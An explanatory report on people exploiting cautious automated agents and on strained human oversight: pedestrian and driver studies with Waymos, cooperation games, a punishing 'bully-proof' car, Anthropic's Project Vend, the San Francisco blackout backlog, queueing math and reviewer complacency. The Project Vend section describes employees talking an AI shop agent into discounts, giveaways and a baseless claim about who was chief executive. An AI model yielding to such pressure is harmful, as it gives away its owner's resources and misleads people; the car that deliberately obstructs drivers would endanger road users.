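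People do not always behave as the game of chicken predicts. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real automated car. In the best-fitting model, they treated a collision as about as bad as losing three seconds. That would be absurd on a real street, but it makes sense if they trusted the experiment to keep them safe. An operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one, so they were relying on the operator's caution at least as much as the car's.

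Other results point the opposite way. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians in the encounters it analysed yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human drivers, perhaps because they were unsure how the machines would respond. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), drivers who met an automated vehicle at an intersection sped up early when it yielded, but then braked and waited before crossing. People need to be confident that a machine will give way before they can exploit its caution, and those who seldom meet one may not have that confidence yet.

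### Cutting in ahead of Waymo vehicles

Drivers face a similar choice when they change lanes. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo vehicles for moments when a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of nearby human drivers. They measured the gap at the moment of entry, from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind.

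| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, vehicle behind at 40 to 65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The cut-ins ahead of Waymos happened at higher speeds, so Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison for vehicles travelling at similar speeds. The gap ahead of the Waymo was still 1.74 metres shorter.

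Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo, which is unexpected if drivers were sure it would brake and took advantage of that. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that such gaps don't last because the Waymo brakes reliably. But they measured the gap at entry, before the Waymo had much time to respond.

They also call the larger speed difference a higher closing speed, and take it as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room. But they define the difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the vehicle behind, so a positive figure means the gap is opening. The Waymo was closing on the other car in only 61 of the 706 cases. At the median figures, the gap grows by about 1.9 metres a second ahead of a Waymo and 1.1 ahead of a human driver, so if the speeds held, the two gaps would be equal after about 2.3 seconds. Drivers who are pulling away faster need less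 room to begin with. The speed-matched check does not account for this because it matches only the speed of the vehicle behind.

The paper also probably misdescribes at least one of its distance measures. The median "minimum distance" during the lane change is 12.1 metres ahead of the Waymo, which is longer than the median gap at entry, but the smallest gap during a manoeuvre cannot be larger than the gap at any one moment of it.

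Even if the difference is real, it could have an innocent explanation. Alhuraish and colleagues contrast deliberate exploitation with what they call implicit recalibration, in which drivers correctly judge that the Waymo brakes well and so feel safe with less room. In both cases the driver relies on the Waymo's caution, and the recordings don't show what the driver intended. The effect on the Waymo seems small. It slowed by a median of 2.4 kilometres an hour in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 for human drivers, and some of that extra slowing may be its own choice.

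A better test would look for cut-ins that forced the Waymo to brake when the other driver could have waited a moment and moved in behind it. If drivers did this often to Waymos but rarely to human drivers, it would show that they were willing to make the Waymo brake for their own convenience. It would also help to check whether gaps shrank as a city's drivers got used to the cars. Waymo published the dataset in 2021, so many of the drivers in it had probably met few driverless cars.

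Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow at least 2 metres of extra room when a driver in the next lane might cut in. That seems prudent, but extra room also leads more drivers to move in, as it does with wave-smoothing cars.

### Games in which people cooperate less with machines

Laboratory games help identify people's motives by controlling what they know. In the Trust game that Karpus and colleagues ran with 403 Americans, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100, which leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so betrayal earned an extra 60 cents. The AI partners cooperated about as often as people had in the same position.

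When second players had been trusted by the first player, 75 per cent returned the favour to a person but only 34 per cent to an AI. They had not expected the AI to be more selfish, since 83 per cent had predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 79 per cent for a person. The game resembles Millard-Ball's crossing in that the second player already knows that the other side has given way, like a pedestrian facing a car that always stops.

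The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the main experiments. The Japanese figures come from a repeat of two of the games with 600 people. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the American results.

| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
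| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | | |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | | |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% | | |

The Stag Hunt result helps to explain the others. In that game, a player who betrays a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. People took advantage of the AI when they stood to gain, but in Stag Hunt they cooperated with it almost as much as with a person, so beating a machine does not seem to have been their main aim. In the Reciprocity game, those who exploited a kind AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a kind person.

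They may have had no reason to feel guilty. If nobody receives the AI's points, taking 100 instead of 70 harms no one, and a sensible person might do that to a machine but never to a human. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in a later round by telling half of the participants that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to general caution during the pandemic. Nobody in these games could harm a particular person by cheating the AI, whereas a driver who takes advantage of a robotaxi makes its passenger wait. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of case needs its own experiments.

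The 2025 paper's abstract describes exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan", which is a little too strong. In the Trust game, Japanese players cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with a person. This difference was not statistically significant, but a small effect could still exist. There is better evidence that the difference was much smaller in Japan than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same. Estimates from one country should therefore not be applied to drivers or office workers everywhere.

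In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's character makes a difference. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some students had human partners, and others had GPT-4 agents that the researchers had told to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the common one.

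Although the cooperative agents nearly always cooperated, players who knew they were facing a machine cooperated with them less than people did with one another. They cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with people. The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, and human cooperation was highest where agents occasionally broke promises. This correlation does not show that an agent would do better by breaking its word, because an agent that responds to how people treat it will break more promises with some people than with others.

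No agent in this experiment could retaliate, because the players never met the same partner twice. But all the agents a player met had the same character, so the player could learn within a few rounds what to expect from the next one. Similarly, a driver may never meet the same robotaxi again, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. A human driver who always gives way does not change how people treat other drivers.

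### A car that punishes bullying

If people take advantage of a car because it always gives way, one remedy is to penalise them for it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this in an online game. A virtual self-driving car and a human player arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way, but the player can drive onto the bridge anyway and force the other car to back off. Each player played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

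In the control group, the car always backed off. In the other group, the car also backed off, but in the next round it punished the player by driving onto the bridge and blocking it. If the player behaved well in a round, the car went back to cooperating in the next.

The researchers calculated the punishment in a simplified version of the game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. Cooper and colleagues added a limit on the other player's reward:

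- The car chooses the strategy that earns it the most, assuming that the human makes the best reply.
- It may only consider strategies that leave the human with no more than a set amount, θ.

With θ at 2 cents, the car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds and then crossed. In the simplified game, a player earns 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by letting the car cross at normal speed. Bullying therefore earns the player about 2 cents more, but the punishment costs them 8 or 10 in the next round. Blocking the bridge for the whole round would punish the player more, but the car would also lose its own reward.

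About 15 per cent of players in each group never bullied the car. Of those who bullied it at least once, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who had faced punishment. One member of the control group called the car "completely submissive". Only 32 per cent of the control group described their driving as fair, compared with 73 per cent of the other group, which suggests that many players knew they were taking advantage of the car.

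The punishing car also sounded its horn, both while a player was bullying it and throughout the punishment round. Cooper and colleagues found that players did not understand the car's behaviour without the horn, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the horn's effect from the punishment's. Players mentioned the lost money in their comments, but over half of those punished bullied the car again, in a game where they were paid by the second and met the same car every time.

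The safety objection is that a car that obstructs people on purpose creates a hazard to prevent a nuisance. Cooper and colleagues rule out punishments such as deliberate crashes, but leave open how their method would work with a real car's safety systems. Even blocking is risky on a public road. Holding the offender at a standstill for eighteen seconds would delay everyone behind them and, on a busy road, could start a stop-and-go wave. The car would also have to tell a bully from someone who had innocently misread it. An angry driver might do something worse than cut in.

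Threatening pedestrians would be worse still. Using the earlier figure for the harm of a crash, a car could deter pedestrians who weigh the risk by failing to stop just over 3 times in every 1,000. But it would then also hit children and people who had not seen it, who were not weighing the risk at all.

### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo has chosen a milder course. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that it was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Waymos now also cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One regular passenger used to avoid them for trips downtown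 after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now uses them there without worry.

Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick gave a different reason for the change. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo also believes assertive cars are more predictable. Exploitation may have contributed to the decision, but neither report offers evidence that it did, or that drivers now take advantage of Waymos less.

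Assertiveness causes problems too. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. According to WDEF, an engineering professor in San Francisco saw another creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

In the crossing game, a car that creeps forward is bluffing, because it will still stop if somebody steps out. A pedestrian who knows this can ignore the bluff, but it may work anyway, since few people want to test a moving car. Taking its turn promptly at a four-way stop is more promising, because the car gives others less opportunity to push in and does not have to threaten anyone.

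### Anthropic's AI shopkeeper

In the best-documented workplace case, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop was a fridge and some baskets of goods. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

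Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked Claudius, an AI agent running a small shop, into issuing numerous discount codes. Claudius then let many other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

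Some of the shop's losses came from Claudius's poor business judgement rather than from exploitation. The steepest fall in the shop's value came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost without doing any research. Customers who paid the listed price were not exploiting it. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

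The shop did better in a second phase, described in the December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Weekly losses had largely stopped, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports steady weekly profits from October. Anthropic had changed a good deal between the phases.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting | Higher but more realistic prices; among the most effective changes |
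| The inventory always displayed what each item had cost | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate result |
| Payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering | Meant to reduce the risk of customers not paying; no separate result |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credit |
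| Better prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 | No separate result |

Seymour Cash, the chief executive, approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. It looks effective if one counts only discounts, but the shop gave up the whole price of an item when it granted a refund or store credit, and only part of the price when it granted a discount. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

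The case for the checking procedure is stronger, partly because it is clear how it would work. An agent that has to look up an item's cost before quoting a price is harder to talk into selling at a loss. But this is Anthropic's judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. The changes overlapped, and the customers changed as well. Anthropic notes that staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer people asking.

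During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to step in. Other staff tried to buy gold bars below market value. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, they also found ways to get things for free.

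The staff started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, partly as a game, and Anthropic treated their efforts as useful testing. The case therefore shows that people can persuade a helpful agent to give away its owner's money, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary employees would try. The staff probably tried more often because they were playing. However, the prizes were mostly snacks and novelties, and the staff eventually got bored, whereas someone with real money at stake might have kept trying.

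Suppliers could take advantage of a company's purchasing agent when they negotiate with it. Wang and colleagues mention that AI agents from the firm Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers. A supplier who deals with such an agent every few months could learn which arguments win a concession and reuse them. If the agent follows the same policy with everyone, suppliers could also share what they learn.

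Project Vend concerned concessions to customers, so it is not evidence about workers who pass unwanted tasks to an agent. Agents are usually meant to take on dull work, so handing it over is exploitation only if it leaves somebody else worse off. Suppose an employee asks the team's agent to write a report assigned to the employee, and a colleague then spends an afternoon correcting it. A human assistant might have refused or asked for a favour in return, but an agent that accepts every request does neither, and it may also get the blame for the report.

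## When requests for human approval arrive faster than people can answer

An agent that asks a person before taking a risky step is harder to talk into a mistake, but it depends on somebody being free to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent requests faster than its staff could answer them, and some cars sat at intersections until somebody replied. A company whose agents wait for approval could have the same problem.

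### The San Francisco blackout

A Waymo car drives itself, but in an ambiguous situation it can send a request for advice to a remote assistant. Assistants only respond to these requests and do not watch or drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey from the same month says that an answer normally takes seconds and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

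Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The timeline below combines Waymo's account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services.

- From about noon, some traffic lights lost power. Waymo reports no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.
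- At 2.18 pm dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation that had caused the outage. A Waymo was blocking traffic there, and the crew had to spend time moving it.
- At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited.
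- At 5.14 pm an ambulance set out towards Natoma Street and met a disabled Waymo on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back.
- Between 6 and 8 pm the city received more reports of stuck robotaxis than at any other time that day.

The outage eventually covered nearly a third of the city. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of just under two stops per car, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by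 itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, but the city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

Not all of these stops were at dark signals. Waymo points out that congestion and other drivers caused some of them. But the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, notes that the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, which can also cause long tailbacks when the lights are out.

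The city's dispatchers then had to queue as well. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes. They were also busier than usual that evening, with 911 calls about 40 per cent above average. The hotline had failed before the blackout too. On 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency operations centre and was warning robotaxi companies to avoid certain areas, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

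### Disagreement over the cause

Waymo attributes the stoppages to caution that it had not adapted to the size of its fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, gave city supervisors a similar explanation in March, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

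That explanation is plausible but hard to check. If all 7,000 crossings had led to requests and each had taken an assistant half a minute, the work would have totalled about 58 hours, which 70 assistants could finish in 50 minutes. An overload would therefore require the requests to have been very concentrated, the answers to have taken much longer than usual, or only a few assistants to have been available and certified for this type of request. The Taxi Workers Alliance complains that Waymo did not disclose how many requests there were, how long the answers took or how many cars stalled at intersections. Those figures are needed to tell these possibilities apart. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven refused to reveal how often remote staff intervene.

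The spike also cannot explain the car that was in the firefighters' way at 2.20 pm, more than two hours before it began.

Other critics put less blame on the cars than on how Waymo ran the fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many to answer. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam can mean freeing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately. Smith called this speculation, and nothing Waymo has published confirms it, but it would explain how a delay in answering one car could hold up several more.

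Smith also thinks Level 3 automation may be a better description than Level 4 for a car that simply pauses in a live lane while it waits for advice, in a way that a human driver would not.

### How long a request waits

Suppose one reviewer answers requests in the order they arrive. On average λ requests arrive per hour, and the reviewer can answer μ per hour. Let L be the average number of unanswered requests, including the one under review, and W the average time from a request to its answer.

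A new request finds L others ahead of it on average. Each takes the reviewer 1/μ hours, and so does the new request itself, so:

W = (L + 1)/μ

In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, L = λW. For example, if 48 requests arrive per hour and each spends a twelfth of an hour in the system, there are four in it at a typical moment. Substituting λW for L and rearranging gives:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

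The wait therefore depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, which is the rate at which they can answer requests minus the rate at which requests arrive. This difference can be small even when both rates are large. The table assumes a reviewer who can answer 60 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
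| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |
| 90 | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by 30 every hour |

Increasing the number of requests from 48 to 57, or by less than a fifth, makes the wait four times as long. With 48 requests, the reviewer's 12 idle minutes in every hour keep the wait down to five minutes, but a manager may be tempted to fill that time.

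The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that review times vary a lot around their average of one minute. If every review took exactly a minute, the average time from request to decision at 57 requests an hour would be 10.5 minutes instead of 20. The formula also assumes a stable queue, so it doesn't apply at 90 requests an hour, when the backlog keeps growing and reaches 60 after two hours. If requests then fall back to 48 an hour, the reviewer can clear only 12 backlogged requests an hour and needs five hours to catch up, so a two-hour surge causes seven hours of disruption.

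Sharing one queue among many reviewers shortens waits considerably, because somebody is usually about to become free. If 70 reviewers each take a minute per request and are busy 95 per cent of the time, a request waits only about ten seconds, compared with 19 minutes for the single reviewer. This is probably why Waymo's answers normally arrive in seconds. The drawback is that there is little warning of overload, because waits stay short until the pool is almost at capacity. A 10 per cent rise in requests would then start a backlog.

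### Requests with a common cause

The formula underestimates waits during a blackout, because the requests are not independent. Suppose 48 requests still arrive per hour, but in groups of 12, four times an hour at random moments. The reviewer is still busy 80 per cent of the time, but the average wait rises from 5 minutes to 32.5. In general, groups of k multiply the average wait by (k + 1)/2. Even if the reviewer is idle when a group of 12 arrives, its members wait through an average of 6.5 reviews, including their own, compared with one for a request that arrives alone.

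When requests arrive independently, a busy ten minutes is likely to be followed by a quieter spell in which the reviewer catches up. During a blackout, requests keep arriving until the power returns, so the average from previous months gives little idea of how many staff are needed.

Whatever causes the requests may also reduce the capacity to answer them. A power outage cut electricity to some of Waymo's own facilities. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo blames the backlog of requests rather than lost connections. Unfamiliar cases also take longer to judge, and a reviewer who needs 90 seconds per request instead of 60 can answer a third fewer requests.

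Unanswered requests can generate more work. A stopped robotaxi delays the cars behind it, some of which may then ask for help too, and it prompts calls from the public and from dispatchers. The order in which operators answer also matters. If three robotaxis are waiting in a line, telling the third one to go achieves nothing until the first has moved. Answering requests in the order they arrive may therefore use operators' limited time on cars that cannot yet move.

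An action that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when hundreds take it at the same time. One self-driving car waiting at a traffic light that has lost power is a nuisance, but many of them can block streets that ambulances need. Testing each car separately would not reveal this problem.

### Agents that wait for approval at work

A single cause can also trigger many requests from office agents. Suppose a supplier's bank details change while agents in the accounts department hold 120 unpaid invoices from it. If each invoice triggers its own approval request, a reviewer who spends a minute on each has two hours' work. The requests all raise the same question, but an inbox that lists them by invoice number hides this. An expired password, a new file format or a revised travel policy could have the same effect.

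A waiting software agent does not block a street, so the delay is less dangerous than on a road. But an office may be worse off in two other ways. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, a software agent can start another task while it waits and soon submit another request, so the backlog can grow faster. An approval can also go out of date. A manager who approves a discount at 9 am may not realise that the agent requested it at 4 pm the day before and that the stock has since sold out.

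Reviewing code or documents takes longer, but the arithmetic is similar. If a team works like a single reviewer who can check 12 code changes per working day, and its developers write 10 a day, a change waits half a day on average. If agents raised the total to 11.5 a day, the average wait would rise to two days, and at 18 the backlog would grow by six changes every day. Anthropic's product team, where an agent is said to produce 65 per cent of the code, must have avoided such delays by reviewing faster, reviewing less or leaving some of the review to software.

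Revisions also use up review capacity. If a quarter of reviews send the change back for another round, 10 new changes a day require about 13.3 reviews a day (10/(1 − 0.25)), which is more than this team can do. Long waits probably increase the fraction sent back, because each change the team accepts may alter code that the waiting changes depend on.

Average waiting time can be a misleading measure of how well a team is coping, because reviewers can shorten it by reading requests less carefully, which weakens oversight. The age of the oldest request and the number of requests that raise the same question are harder to improve in this way.

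### Remedies for overload

The simplest remedy is often to require approval for fewer actions. In the example above, removing 9 of the 57 hourly requests would cut the average wait from 20 minutes to 5, but nobody would catch errors in the actions that no longer need approval. Good candidates for removal are actions that people nearly always approve and can easily reverse. A high approval rate alone is not enough, because reviewers may be approving without looking, and one refusal in a thousand might prevent the deletion of a database.

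Asking a person does not guarantee a safe decision either. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Dropping a type of request therefore reduces safety less than it would if people always answered correctly.

A company can instead hire more reviewers. To answer 90 requests an hour in an average of five minutes, it would need enough reviewers to handle 102 an hour. At the normal rate of 48 requests an hour, those reviewers would be idle more than half the time. Waymo told city supervisors that it can increase the number of assistants as demand rises and that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. A company can call in extra people for a storm forecast a day ahead, but this works less well for a sudden event such as a substation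 fire.

Batching means reviewing similar requests together. If a reviewer can check ten similar requests in three minutes, capacity rises from 60 an hour to 200. At 57 requests an hour, a request would wait about five minutes for its batch to fill and three for the review, a total of eight minutes instead of 20. But at 12 requests an hour, the total would be over 25 minutes, compared with little more than one without batching. Batches should therefore have a time limit as well as a set size. Batching also reduces safety, because reviewers can more easily miss an unusual request among nine ordinary ones.

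When requests have a common cause, one decision that covers them all is usually better. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. California has given local officials a similar power over robotaxi fleets. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they can close an emergency zone electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

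Making one decision for many cases can reduce hours of work to minutes, but a mistake then affects every case. If the supplier's new bank details come from a fraudster, a single wrong approval sends all 120 payments to the wrong account. Reviewing the invoices one at a time might not prevent this, since the reviewer would rely on the same false message each time. Phoning the supplier would be a better use of the two hours. A shared decision also needs exceptions. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could have been wrong.

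A safe default determines what an agent does if no answer comes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe if a remote assistant does not respond for any reason, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter describes a similar response to a lost connection, but in its account of the blackout, cars waited at intersections until somebody answered. The software may treat a lost connection differently from a working connection to a person who is too busy to reply, but the effect on the traffic behind is much the same.

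Giving agents a default action to take when no one answers makes waiting less harmful, but it doesn't shorten the queue. A default can also fail when many agents use it at once. One truck can pull over on an empty hard shoulder, but fifty robotaxis on the same street may not all find a space. In an office, saving a draft or leaving a record unchanged is usually safe, though doing nothing can be harmful if the request is for an urgent security fix. Approving requests automatically after a deadline is the fastest default, but it removes oversight when reviewers are busiest.

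Prioritising requests can also reduce the harm. According to the SFCTA summary, Waymo has introduced a form of triage for operational problems. A company might first answer requests that block other work, then those with a deadline. California's new rules effectively give first responders priority by requiring companies to answer their calls within 30 seconds. Prioritising some requests makes the others wait longer, and the least urgent might never get an answer unless there is a limit on that wait.

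Limits on work in progress cap the backlog. If each of 20 agents may have only one unanswered request and must pause until it gets a reply, the backlog can never exceed 20 requests. If each review takes one minute, the last request in line waits about 20 minutes. The agents do less work, but at 90 requests an hour they were producing more work than people had time to approve. Such a limit is a good safeguard when nobody has yet worked out what the requests have in common, because it works even when the cause is unknown.

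For a fleet of robotaxis, the equivalent is to put fewer cars on the road. Waymo did this before heavy rain on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at about 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), from the incident registry The Machine Record. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Having fewer cars out probably reduced the number that got stuck, but it did not help those already in the water, and people who wanted a ride during the storm had to find other transport.

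## Human reviewers who approve work without checking it well

Overloaded reviewers can clear their queue by approving requests without reading them, but people also approve bad work when they have plenty of time. Their attention fades when they watch a machine that is nearly always right, and their skills decay when the machine does the work that kept them in practice. They may also feel that someone else, or the machine, is responsible for the result.

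Suppose a manager approves a budget in which an agent has added up a column wrongly. If the manager sees the mistake as soon as a colleague points to the column, the cause was probably a lapse of attention. If the manager studies the column and still can't find anything wrong, they lack the skill. If they would have checked the sum in their own budget but didn't bother with this one, the likelier cause is a weak sense of responsibility. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies, since rest won't restore a lost skill and training does little for someone who thinks the sums are another person's job.

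### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems of attention and skill in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She observed that automation leaves the operator to monitor the machine and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, often the hardest parts of the job.

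Bainbridge relied on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary, recommends considering this before relying on a driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. In 1,000 displays, that is 35 of 500 tools missed in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. If reviewing an agent's work is similar, a more accurate agent leaves fewer uncaught errors in total, but the reviewer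 catches a smaller share of the errors it makes.

Reviewers need skill even if they never have to take over the work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire. The same could happen in an accounts department whose junior staff have only ever approved an agent's reconciliations.

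Later studies support the concern about skill, with some qualifications. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays. This second result is more worrying for office work, which is nearly all thinking.

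Doctors who use AI may become less skilled at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the fall.

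Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a machine because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't check its decisions by making them all again, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A reviewer of an AI agent's 40-page report is in much the same position, and a wrong report can look acceptable.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Regaining control of a car takes longer than putting a hand on the wheel. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers in a simulator take over from an automated car when it asked them to, in non-emergency conditions. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about four and a half seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about six seconds for those who had been reading, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers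 180 metres.

Drivers take even longer to drive well again. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), another simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

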